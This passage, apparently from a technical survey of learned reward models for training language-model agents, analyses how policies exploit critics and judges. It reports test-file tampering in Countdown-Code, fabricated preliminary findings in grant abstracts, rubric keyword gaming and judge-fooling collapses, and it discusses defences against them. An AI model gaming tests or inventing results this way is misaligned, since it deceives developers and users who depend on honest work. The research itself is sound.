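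Handwritten step rewards can be even stricter. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes ARTIST, a method that rewards an agent for issuing the correct sequence of function calls. If a developer copied that sequence from the booking recordings, sorting and opening the policy page would both be required.

GRACE can make the opposite mistake. On BabyAI, it treated only the last state of each demonstration as a good example, which discards incidental steps but can also discard necessary ones. On a level that requires opening two doors in order, its rewards often ignored the order. On the sorting level, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. In the booking task, a reward based on the confirmation page could not require opening the policy page, and could require free cancellation only if the confirmation mentions it.

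The variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. If the expert passes over a cheaper non-refundable room, that rules out the reward for dates and price alone. If the expert books a room marked "free cancellation" in the search results without opening its policy page, that rules out the reward that requires opening the page. A single labelled failure can rule out both. If someone marks the second row of the table as a failure, only the free-cancellation reward still fits. Sapora and colleagues similarly suggest fixing GRACE's errors with a relevant bad trajectory.

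### Rewards learned from progress scores

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gets such labels from the environment, which reports whether a run succeeded or how much of the task it completed. Demonstrations play a smaller part, with about 3,100 expert trajectories used to train an initial policy by SFT. The reward model then learns from that policy's attempts on three tasks: online shopping (WebShop), ALFWorld, and science experiments in a simulated laboratory (SciWorld).

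The reward model has three versions, all using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the explicit version, a tree search tries several of the policy's actions from a state, plays complete runs from each result, and averages the final scores to estimate how promising the state is. The reward model learns to predict these averages. The implicit version skips the search and samples 16 complete runs per task. It trains a likelihood ratio to match their final scores, and this ratio then splits into a score for each step. The judge-based version prompts a model, without further training, to pick the best run.

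In the booking task, suppose runs that pass through the policy page average 0.9 and runs that skip it average 0.6, because the environment checks for free cancellation. The explicit model would learn that the page is valuable. If the environment checks only dates and price, both averages might be 0.9, and the model would learn that the page doesn't matter. Progress scores therefore resolve the ambiguity only if the environment checks the user's actual requirements. The tree search also has to return to the same state many times, which is possible in a simulator but not on a website that charges a credit card.

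The table shows results from having each reward model choose among five runs. The first score column is an average over nine tasks, six of them new to the reward model, using a policy that had no SFT on agent tasks. The other columns use the SFT policy.

| How the run was chosen | Nine tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run, no choice | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
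| Judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

Choosing runs with the judge did slightly worse than not choosing, though a stronger model might do better. The judge had the best score of the four on one group of tool-use tasks, where Xia and colleagues think the search space is smaller. The implicit model matched the explicit one on ALFWorld but gained little on the nine tasks overall. One possible reason is that its training fixes only the total reward for each run, so the reward for individual steps is only loosely determined, as Gao and colleagues argued for mathematics. In a test on planning puzzles, the implicit model also got worse when it had many runs to choose from.

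The explicit model worked for policies it had not trained on, raising the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 62.4 to 74.9. But it lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 80.0 to 48.3 on the tool-use tasks where the judge had done well. Xia and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished runs. They also used the explicit model to decide after each step which unfinished runs to continue. They left training a policy on the rewards to future work.

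### Step rewards from ranked runs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do train the policy. Their method, iStar, ranks the policy's runs on each task and trains a reward model on pairs of better and worse runs. The reward for an action is a likelihood ratio, with the previous version of the policy as the reference:

$$r(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

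Here x is the task, o₁ to o_t are the observations so far, and an action includes the reasoning before it. The policy's advantage for each action combines two normalised scores, one for the whole run and one for that step. If a run fails at payment, every action in it receives the run's low score, but a sound search at the start can still have a higher advantage than the faulty payment.

On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with iStar succeeded 86.5% of the time, averaged over three training runs. The same algorithm reached 77.4% with only the outcome reward, and PRIME, which scores individual tokens, reached 81.5%. In a separate test with one training run each, replacing iStar's step scores with token scores lowered success from 89.1% to 82.0%. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in very fine-grained rewards. Fanconi and colleagues had similar trouble with dense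 rewards for reasoning traces.

iStar needs something to rank the runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, recommends it for tasks without a verifier for intermediate steps, but on WebShop the environment still checks the result. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations, GPT-4o scores how well each speaker achieved a private goal. The reward can therefore be learned without a verifier, but it depends on a fixed judge, which also graded the final results. The iStar paper reports gains of 14% and 48% in hard conversations, but these are increases of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale (from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16), or about 2% and 7%.

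A developer who has only demonstrations could treat the expert's behaviour as the preferred option in each pair. *From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced StepAgent, which does this one action at a time. It cuts each expert trajectory after every action and asks the agent what it would do in the same state. One version trains the policy directly to prefer the expert's action, and the other infers a step reward by inverse reinforcement learning. Neither needs step labels or complete runs in the environment. However, the agent practises only in states that the expert reached, and skipping the policy page would count as a mistake every time. The same limits apply to the coding agent that Deng, Hsu and colleagues trained to match an expert's commands.

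In Xia and colleagues' comparison, StepAgent scored 67.6 on WebShop, 76.1 on ALFWorld and 64.1 on SciWorld. Their own SFT policy scored 61.4, 71.6 and 66.6 without a reward model. The two policies were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that step-by-step comparison with an expert adds a few points at most.

*PAIR* (2026) computes step rewards from the agent's own internal representations. It doesn't need complete runs, an outside judge or a separately trained reward model, and it doesn't need correct answers at runtime. It may still use correct answers earlier, to learn which internal patterns go with success.

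### Judging recordings of computer use

For agents that operate a computer, Song and colleagues' reward model, ExeVRM, scores a video of the screen made from one screenshot per step. It doesn't take the agent's reasoning or commands as input, so it can score people and different agents in the same way.

Most recordings of computer use are successes, so Song and colleagues had to create failed examples. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and asked for a plausible instruction that the recording does not fulfil, along with the step where the mismatch becomes clear. They checked the results by hand. For example, a recording of a booking for 14 to 16 May becomes a failure when paired with the instruction "book 14 to 17 May", and the mismatch appears when the expert picks the dates. Because the recorded actions are still an expert's, a reward model can't detect the failure by style.

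The 8-billion-parameter ExeVRM was trained on about 53,000 examples. Roughly 23,000 of them were runs by 30 agents on the OSWorld benchmark, whose scripts had marked 32% of the runs as successful. The method therefore uses a verifier as well as demonstrations. ExeVRM judged success correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. Developers can also test such models on *CUARewardBench* (2025), which contains computer-use trajectories annotated for the outcome and for individual steps.

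Changing the instruction teaches a reward model which steps fulfil the explicit request. But in the Lisbon booking, the user never mentioned cancellation. The expert may have opened the policy page because people who book travel usually want to be able to cancel. If so, the reward model could not learn this preference from rewritten instructions, and would accept a non-refundable room.

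## How these rewards are exploited

A reward model may accept a non-refundable room because nothing in its training data showed that the user wanted free cancellation. This mistake does little harm while the model only grades recordings, but a policy trained on its reward can learn to exploit it.

### Length and other shortcuts

Damani and colleagues tested what happens when a critic can use a shortcut. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories from Reddit prompts, with 25,000 highly rated human stories as demonstrations. The model's reward was the critic's score multiplied by the verdict of a fixed judge. The critic read the stories themselves in one run, and in another it read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

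The critic that read whole stories relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the judge approved them less often than stories from the run with descriptions, which was also more stable.

The swings make sense because the critic is trained to tell the policy's stories from human ones. Suppose human stories run to about 600 words and the policy's to 400. Length alone then identifies most of the policy's stories, so the critic rewards longer ones. The reward doesn't penalize going past 600 words until the critic has been updated a few more times, so the policy might reach 900. Excessive length then identifies the policy's stories, and the critic starts rewarding shorter ones. As long as length distinguishes the stories this well, training does little to make the critic learn anything about plot.

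Without retraining, nothing reverses the trend, which is why answers grew so long in GAD after Ye and colleagues froze the critic.

Descriptions help because they keep the shortcut out of what the critic reads, but they can leave out real flaws too. In the same experiment, stories from the SFT model often got stuck in repetitive loops, which a summary of plot and tone could easily miss. VARL's fixed judge still reads the whole story, so it can penalise the repetition, but a critic used alone would see only the description.

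### What a fixed judge keeps rewarding

A fixed judge can't adapt when the policy finds outputs that the judge wrongly rewards. Bou and colleagues showed this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research abstracts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Haiku compared a generated abstract with a real one and had to pick the real one. The policy earned a reward of 1 if Haiku picked wrongly and 0 otherwise. Haiku's prompt even described the real abstracts as medical and biomedical.

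The reward rose steadily throughout training, but by step 2,000, 125 of the 128 abstracts in a batch were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic. Bou and colleagues print two of these abstracts, both of which earned the full reward. Both describe a 28-day experiment with polyethylene particles and give the oysters' mean shell length as 57.2 mm. Their wording otherwise differs enough that a search for copied sentences would probably have missed the problem.

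Haiku judged one pair at a time, so it could not detect that almost every abstract was about oysters. The policy's instruction was also the same every time, so a topic that misled Haiku once could mislead it again on the next prompt. A critic that was still being trained would have learned this pattern, because oysters would have become the easiest way to recognise the policy's abstracts. Bou and colleagues' run with a trained critic avoided this collapse.

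The judge in Damani and colleagues' story experiment caused a milder collapse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each story with a human one and rewarded the policy when its story won. After training on this reward alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% had overwritten prose, compared with almost none from the other methods. These stories still won slightly more comparisons than VARL's when GPT-5.5 judged them with a different prompt, so a check with another judge would not have exposed the problem.

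Adding a critic counteracts this kind of collapse. If 50% of the policy's stories and 10% of human stories are ominous, an ideal critic that uses only tone gives ominous stories a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17, and other stories 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64. An ominous story that wins its comparison therefore receives about a quarter of the reward of any other winner. With the critic, the policy won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%, and its mix of styles stayed much closer to the human one. The measurement favours the critic somewhat, because the critic read descriptions of tone and style, which were among the features that GPT-5.5 labelled in the evaluation.

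The obvious alternative, a stronger KL penalty, kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the improvement in win rate. Even with the strongest penalty that Damani and colleagues tried, the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

Rubrics divide a judge's task into small questions, but the judge can still answer them wrongly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy learns to exploit these errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and asked three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whether the responses met them. They counted the training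 judge's decision as wrong only if all three models disagreed with it.

The table compares this with how often each training judge wrongly credited the untrained model, relative to a majority of the same three models.

| Domain | Training judge | Wrong credits before training (% of all verdicts) | Wrong credits during training (% of new credits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
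| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

The two columns count different things, but they suggest why a judge that seems acceptable in a test can be a poor reward. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts before training. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong, because training had reinforced whatever earned credit, including responses credited by mistake. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train their rubric policies and to grade the medical ones.

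GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited responses about one-seventh as often as GPT-4o-mini, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36.0% of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. For example, a response might mention the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity but leave out the repeat blood test that the criterion also requires. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the response only implied as if it were stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

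Shan and Shao describe a cruder version in which a policy repeats the rubric's keywords without doing the work, for example by writing that it has ensured safety. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. Fan and Yoon found that GPT-4o-mini usually kept giving credit after they deleted the passage that had earned it, which suggests that such assertions could earn credit too.

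Yu and colleagues trained a judge to score rubrics for image questions, then tested it on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones designed to get undeserved credit. A quarter of the bad responses never gave a final answer, although their working might mention the right one. Another quarter exploited weaknesses that the researchers had found by attacking the judge.

| Judge's setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | Credit with no final answer (%) | Credit for attacks (%) |
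| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer hidden, program checks the extracted answer | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Correct answer visible to the judge | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| No program check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

All three setups look equally good on ordinary responses, so a developer who tests only those would see no reason to hide the answer or use a program. The setups differ on the responses that training encourages a policy to write. Irrelevant responses were a smaller problem and earned credit only 1.5% of the time in the best setup.

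Under GRPO, even a modest judge error rate can have a large effect. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses with no final answer, and the judge has an 11.5% chance of wrongly giving each one full credit. If the errors are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one response gets credit. If exactly one does, its advantage is about +3.9, so the update strongly reinforces it.

A stronger judge is the most direct defence, but it costs more, and GPT-OSS-120B still gave credit wrongly throughout training. The other option is to detect when the scores stop reflecting answer quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by grading the policy every 20 steps on questions unlike its training data, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign.

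Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at the right point would have helped the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, which peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

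### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even if a judge scores every criterion in a rubric correctly, the total score can favor a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They found that strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria only require a response to mention something, so a policy can meet them by mentioning more things.

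*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

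| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score that papers usually report and cut the other score by more than half. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for it, one of which was that the response not bury the referral in text. In another case, its advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

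When a reward sums the scores for separate criteria, easy criteria can make up for hard ones. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water earn the same reward if they carry equal weight, but the reminder is much easier to learn. Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so neither the deletion nor the unnecessary test had a clearly larger effect than rewording.

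The obvious suspect is length, since the trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one. But shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness where it was. ProRubric instead groups the criteria by stage of care and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. Let the group's criteria have a combined weight of w̃ in a rubric with total weight W, and let p be the probability of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Raising the probability of meeting criterion i then changes the expected reward at the rate

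$$\frac{\tilde w}{W}\prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and naming a drug is one of three in a group. In a weighted sum, it always adds 0.1. In the group, it adds only 0.012 if the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, but 0.24 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group that it has nearly mastered.

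ProRubric also adds a sentence to each group describing a failure that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this addition, the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points in the editing experiment. But the group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

Grouping recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so the table's last row is still well below the untrained model. Giving one overall rating based on the original list of criteria recovered about as much. Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall rating beat a weighted sum, so a developer could try that simple change first. A language model scored appropriateness using the physicians' criteria, and no clinician graded the answers. The harm also seems to depend on the field. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's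 medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but both nearly always preferred the trained policy's writing.

Other defences change what the rubric covers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fall while the total rises, because the policy favours the aspects of quality that the most criteria cover. They have responses compete within each aspect separately, so an aspect with ten criteria doesn't outweigh one with two. They also use an overall preference signal to find aspects that the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to specialise in a few easily satisfied criteria, but it doesn't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training starts, and can be combined with the other defences.

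### Findings that nobody made

A critic trained on real work can reward a policy for claims that would be true in an expert's text but are false in its own. One example is the mouse results the policy invented for a kidney nanomedicine. For another abstract, Bou and colleagues gave the policy a title about finding transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, to restore old bone marrow. The policy wrote that a new screening method had identified one, Zfp335, as critical, and that preliminary data showed it to be defective in old stem cells. The real abstract only proposes experiments to find such factors. The invented version fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators.

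An ideal critic would reward this behaviour. Suppose 70% of funded abstracts report preliminary findings, while only 10% of the policy's do. A critic that uses only this feature scores abstracts with findings 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.88, and abstracts without them 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. The policy learns to claim findings until 70% of its abstracts do, and the critic then scores both kinds 0.5.

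Retraining the critic doesn't help, because it is already working as intended. Length and ominous stories stopped earning reward once the policy overused them, but invented findings will stop earning it only if the policy claims findings more often than real applicants do. If the policy became more honest and claimed findings only 40% of the time, the critic's reward would push that rate back up.

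The policy has no findings to report because its prompt contains only a title, so Bou and colleagues' proposal to provide real results addresses the cause. A simpler option might be to remove sentences about preliminary findings from the funded abstracts before training. The critic would then have no examples from which to learn to reward such sentences, and applicants could add their own findings. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a critic might still reward other claims it can't check, such as the size of a patient population.

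### Demonstrations that cheat

Sometimes the expert work itself contains the exploit. Damani and colleagues studied this with Countdown-Code, in which the policy gets one file for its solution and another that contains the test. For example, it has to write an expression equal to 56 using the numbers 2, 29 and 54. It must return both files and leave the test unchanged, but nothing prevents it from editing the test so that anything passes. The training reward depends on whether the solution passes the policy's copy of the test. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against the original test, and defined the hacking rate as the difference between the two pass rates.

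OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the 15,000 demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B on the demonstrations with SFT, after which it rarely cheated but solved only about 20% of the problems. Verifiable-reward training then raised its cheating rate above 96%. Adding the critic with VARL lowered that rate to 1% and raised the true success rate to about 60%, close to the result of training on the original test.

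Training on the flawed test failed, which isn't surprising. An edited test always passes, while an honest attempt passes about one time in five, so cheating earns about five times as much reward. Damani and colleagues also tried KL penalties with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but neither prevented the cheating. They point out that a cheating output reuses most of the tokens of an honest one, so the penalty differs little between them.

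The KL penalty is small enough to explain the failure. If the policy goes from cheating 5% of the time to 96%, and nothing else about its outputs changes, the KL divergence is about 2.7. A coefficient of 0.01 then subtracts about 0.03 from the objective, while the average reward rises by about 0.73.

VARL multiplies the critic's score by the test result, so cheating can earn less than an honest attempt. If 96% of the policy's passing outputs and 10% of the demonstrations cheat, an ideal critic scores cheating 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09, and honest solutions 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or 0.96. An honest attempt that succeeds one time in five then earns 0.19 on average, about twice as much as cheating. In VARL's training run, cheating became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to identify it as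 the policy's work.

That explanation is probably right but incomplete. Even an ideal critic wouldn't bring the cheating rate down to 1%, because a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat 10% of the time. The critic doesn't penalise cheating as long as it is no more common in the policy's passing outputs than in the demonstrations, so cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt that might fail. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn the same as cheating only when about 61% of the policy's passing outputs cheat. If they succeed 60% of the time, that share falls to about 21%.

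So the real critic must have penalised cheating more than an ideal one would. One possible reason is its replay buffer. Half of the policy outputs in each critic batch are sampled from all the policy's past submissions that passed, so the cheating from around step 30 stays in the critic's training data after the policy has stopped cheating. Another possible reason is that edited tests are very easy to recognise, and a neural classifier may become overconfident about them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If either is right, the 1% depends on details of the training procedure, and a developer shouldn't count on the same result elsewhere.

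Multiplying the scores was also important. When Damani and colleagues added the critic's score to the test result instead, a cheating output still earned a full point from the test, and the method was much less effective against cheating. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results because fixes that looked human were already close to the original program and the two rewards conflicted less.

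Bou and colleagues saw little test tampering in their version of the task, even without a verifier in the reward. They had removed every reference solution that changed the test file, and the critic's input indicated whether the policy had changed it. Since no expert solution changed the file, an ideal critic would give any solution that did a score of 0. When a program can detect the cheating, cleaning the demonstrations is a much simpler defence than relying on a critic. For treatment plans or essays, a developer would first have to know what cheating looks like.

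### Exploits that survive retraining

Retraining the critic works best on habits that the policy has and the experts don't. Writing only about oysters, making stories ominous and editing tests all became easier to detect as they became more common. But retraining corrects an exploit only after the policy has started using it. Bou and colleagues saw dips in critic accuracy on grant abstracts, and a developer who stops training during such a dip gets a policy with a new exploit. The developer can't detect it from the critic's scores, because the exploit raises them.

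Bou and colleagues also note that the policy may keep using a feature after the critic has learned not to reward it. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so if every abstract in the group has the feature, they all lose the same amount of reward and the policy gets no signal to drop it. The policy can learn to drop the feature only if the abstracts in a group vary in whether they have it. Very uniform outputs may therefore be harder to correct than occasional bad ones.

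A critic also can't penalise an exploit that it can't recognise. In the Python puzzle, the policy plateaued or even got worse with smaller critics, but kept improving with larger ones. A developer can see this happening when a program can check the answers. With a treatment plan, a policy that had passed the limit of its critic's medical knowledge might look the same as one that had matched the experts, since the critic would be guessing in both cases.

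Other exploits occur in the reasoning trace, which the critics in RARO, RAL and VARL never read. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether it came from sound reasoning, irrelevant reasoning or a lucky guess. When the answer is a number, a policy can't often guess it correctly, so bad reasoning usually lowers its reward. But a grant abstract or a treatment plan can be convincing even if the reasoning behind it is poor.

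The reasoning traces for the grant abstracts became more specific during training, although they were not rewarded directly. Bou and colleagues found that later traces started from the preliminary findings, derived hypotheses from them and considered alternative explanations. A reader of such a trace could see that the model had made up the findings, because the prompt contained only a title. The critic read only the finished abstract, where the same findings looked like a reason to fund the work.

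Giving the critic the traces would bring back the problem of style and require expert traces for comparison. It could also teach the policy to write traces that look sound. A developer could instead have people or another model read a sample of the traces, without using their verdicts in the reward. That wouldn't correct the policy during training, but the policy would have no incentive to hide its reasoning from those readers.

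## Comparison with verifiable-reward training

A developer deciding whether to trust an inferred reward would want to compare a policy trained on it with one trained the same way but with a verifier's reward. Four of the groups whose methods appear above ran such comparisons, and their results disagree.

### The results side by side

The table shows the share of test problems that each policy solved, as graded by a verifier. The RARO rows come from Cai and colleagues, who use one model as both policy and critic, so the critic is always the same size as the policy. The RAL rows come from Bou and colleagues, who also tried critics larger than the policy.

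| Task | Policy | Verifier (%) | Critic as large as the policy (%) | Larger critic (%) | SFT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown (RARO) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.7 | 54.4 | not tried | 40.7 |
| Countdown (RARO) | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.5 | 49.7 | not tried | not given |
| DeepMath (RARO) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.9 | 41.3 | not tried | 35.7 |
| DeepMath (RARO) | Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8 | 49.1 | not tried | 39.0 |
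| DeepMath (RARO) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 57.5 | not tried | 42.3 |
| Multiplication (RAL) | Qwen3-0.6B | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 0.5 |
| Countdown-Code (RAL) | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 44.9 |
| Molecule to formula (RAL) | Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 94.5 |

RARO always scored lower than training with the verifier. The gap was small on Countdown, where RARO achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement over the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 2.0% of the puzzles. On DeepMath, RARO achieved 55%, 59% and 60% of the verifier's improvement at the three model sizes. Cai and colleagues fairly describe RARO's scaling with model size as similar to the verifier's, but the accuracy gap was 9.6, 6.7 and 8.7 points and did not clearly narrow as the models grew.

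RAL with a critic the same size as the policy also scored lower than training with the verifier, by 7.7 points on multiplication and 14 on Countdown-Code. Larger critics put RAL ahead by about nine of the 800 test questions on multiplication and 16 on Countdown-Code. Both leads are within the margin of error, so RAL only matched the verifier on these tasks. Its 13.7-point lead on the chemistry task is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but plain SFT did better than both.

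Bou and colleagues label their Countdown-Code figures "reward", and their verifier gives 0.2 to a well-formed solution that fails. The figures could therefore be average rewards, but the widths of their confidence intervals fit pass rates. If the figures were average rewards, the pass rates would be about 82% for training with the verifier and 85% for RAL, and the ranking would be the same.

In all nine pairs of model and dataset that Fanconi and colleagues tested, R-AIRL also performed worse than a reward for matching the expert's final answer.

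The verifier results may not show the best that training with a verifier can achieve. On Countdown, moving from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters lowered accuracy with both the verifier and RARO, and both 3-billion-parameter policies got worse late in training. Cai and colleagues suspect a technical fault, in which the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities. They also removed normalisation steps that they found harmful from RARO's version of GRPO, but ran the verifier baseline with a standard version. A better-tuned verifier run might have widened the gap between the verifier and RARO.

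When Cai and colleagues let each policy make several attempts at each problem and chose one of them, RARO overtook the verifier-trained policy on Countdown, 75.0% to 71.0%. In the same kind of test on DeepMath with the largest model, the verifier-trained policy stayed ahead, 76.9% to 68.4%, but a table in the paper indicates that its attempt was chosen using the known answers.

### Critic size and training length

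On multiplication, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter critics nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. Countdown-Code needed much larger critics. A 14-billion-parameter critic approached the verifier's result, and only the 32-billion-parameter one passed it, after 4,000 steps. That critic was about 19 times as large as the policy.

A critic of that size is practical when the policy has 1.7 billion parameters, and the developer can discard the critic after training. But a company training its strongest model has no critic 19 times as large, and probably none that is more capable. The results with a critic and policy of equal size are therefore a better guide to that case, and in most of them training with the verifier worked better.

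Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for more steps than the baselines because it has to learn its reward. It ran for up to 3,000 steps on multiplication, 10,000 on Countdown-Code and 15,000 on the chemistry task. They reported each run's best score on the held-out questions. A longer run has more chances to score well by luck, and on multiplication nine extra correct answers would account for RAL's whole lead. A stricter comparison would use the same amount of computation for both rewards and choose the checkpoint on separate questions.

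A large critic could also memorise the expert answers over a long training run, and its score would then be close to a comparison with an answer key. The critic trains on the same expert answer every time a question comes up. At 128 questions per step, RAL's multiplication run goes through its 20,000 training questions about 19 times. The Countdown-Code run repeats its questions about 43 times and the chemistry run about 54 times.

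If the critic had memorised the expert demonstrations, the policy's test results would still be valid, because the test questions are new, but they would imply less about other fields. A critic that has memorised one doctor's treatment plan is a poor judge of a different plan that is just as good. A developer could check for memorisation by testing the critic on questions it never trained on.

It is also unclear how much of the reward came from the expert answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model can already do a lot of arithmetic, and the critic's prompt listed the rules of a valid Countdown-Code solution. Training a policy without ever updating the critic would show how much the expert answers added. Bou and colleagues ran a fixed judge only for research abstracts, where it failed badly.

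### Why one critic learned correctness and another did not

The results of Damani and colleagues seem to contradict RAL's. When they left the verifier's verdict out of VARL and trained policies on the critic's score alone, accuracy did not improve meaningfully on Countdown-Code or on bug fixing. The two groups used nearly the same Countdown-Code task, so we can compare their set-ups in detail.

| | VARL's critic-only run | RAL |
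| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy at the start | Qwen2.5-3B after SFT | Qwen3-1.7B, already able to reason |
| Critic | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Demonstrations | 15,000 by o4-mini, 10% of which cheat | 15,000 by GPT-5.5, all correct |
| Training steps | about 117 | up to 10,000 |
| Attempts by the policy | about 120,000 | up to 5.1 million |
| Longest output (tokens) | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Result | about 20%, as before training | 71.8% to 87.8% |

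Training length is the most likely explanation. VARL's run passed through the data once, and only the critic trained for the first 20 steps. RAL needed about 2 million attempts to overtake its verifier, 17 times as many as VARL's policy made. A verifier's reward is informative from the first step, so a short run favours it. With the verdict included, VARL's policy rose from about 20% to 60% in the same 117 steps.

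Critic size matters less here, since RAL's smallest critic still brought the policy to 71.8%. The older starting model doesn't explain the failure either. RARO raised a smaller Qwen2.5 model from 2.0% to 54.4% on a similar puzzle, although RARO's critic writes out its reasoning before each verdict, unlike VARL's.

The bug-fixing result is harder to explain away. The critic started as a copy of the 7-billion-parameter policy, and training on it alone lasted about 172 steps. Damani and colleagues reason that if the critic could easily learn correctness from the demonstrations, its score would act as a verifier and accuracy would rise.

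Longer training might help, but this task is also much harder for the critic. Checking a Countdown expression takes three additions or multiplications, while checking a program requires working out what the code does on inputs the critic hasn't been given. The size of the edit, by contrast, is easy to detect and separates human fixes from the policy's. No one has tried a large critic and several thousand training steps on this task. That would be the most useful next experiment, because programs have as many irrelevant features that could mislead the critic as essays do, but tests can still check whether they are correct.

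### Partial credit

Bou and colleagues suggest that a critic could beat a verifier because it can score one wrong answer above another, so GRPO can still learn from a group of attempts that are all wrong. With eight attempts per question, 66% of groups contain no correct answer if the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and 17% if it succeeds 20% of the time.

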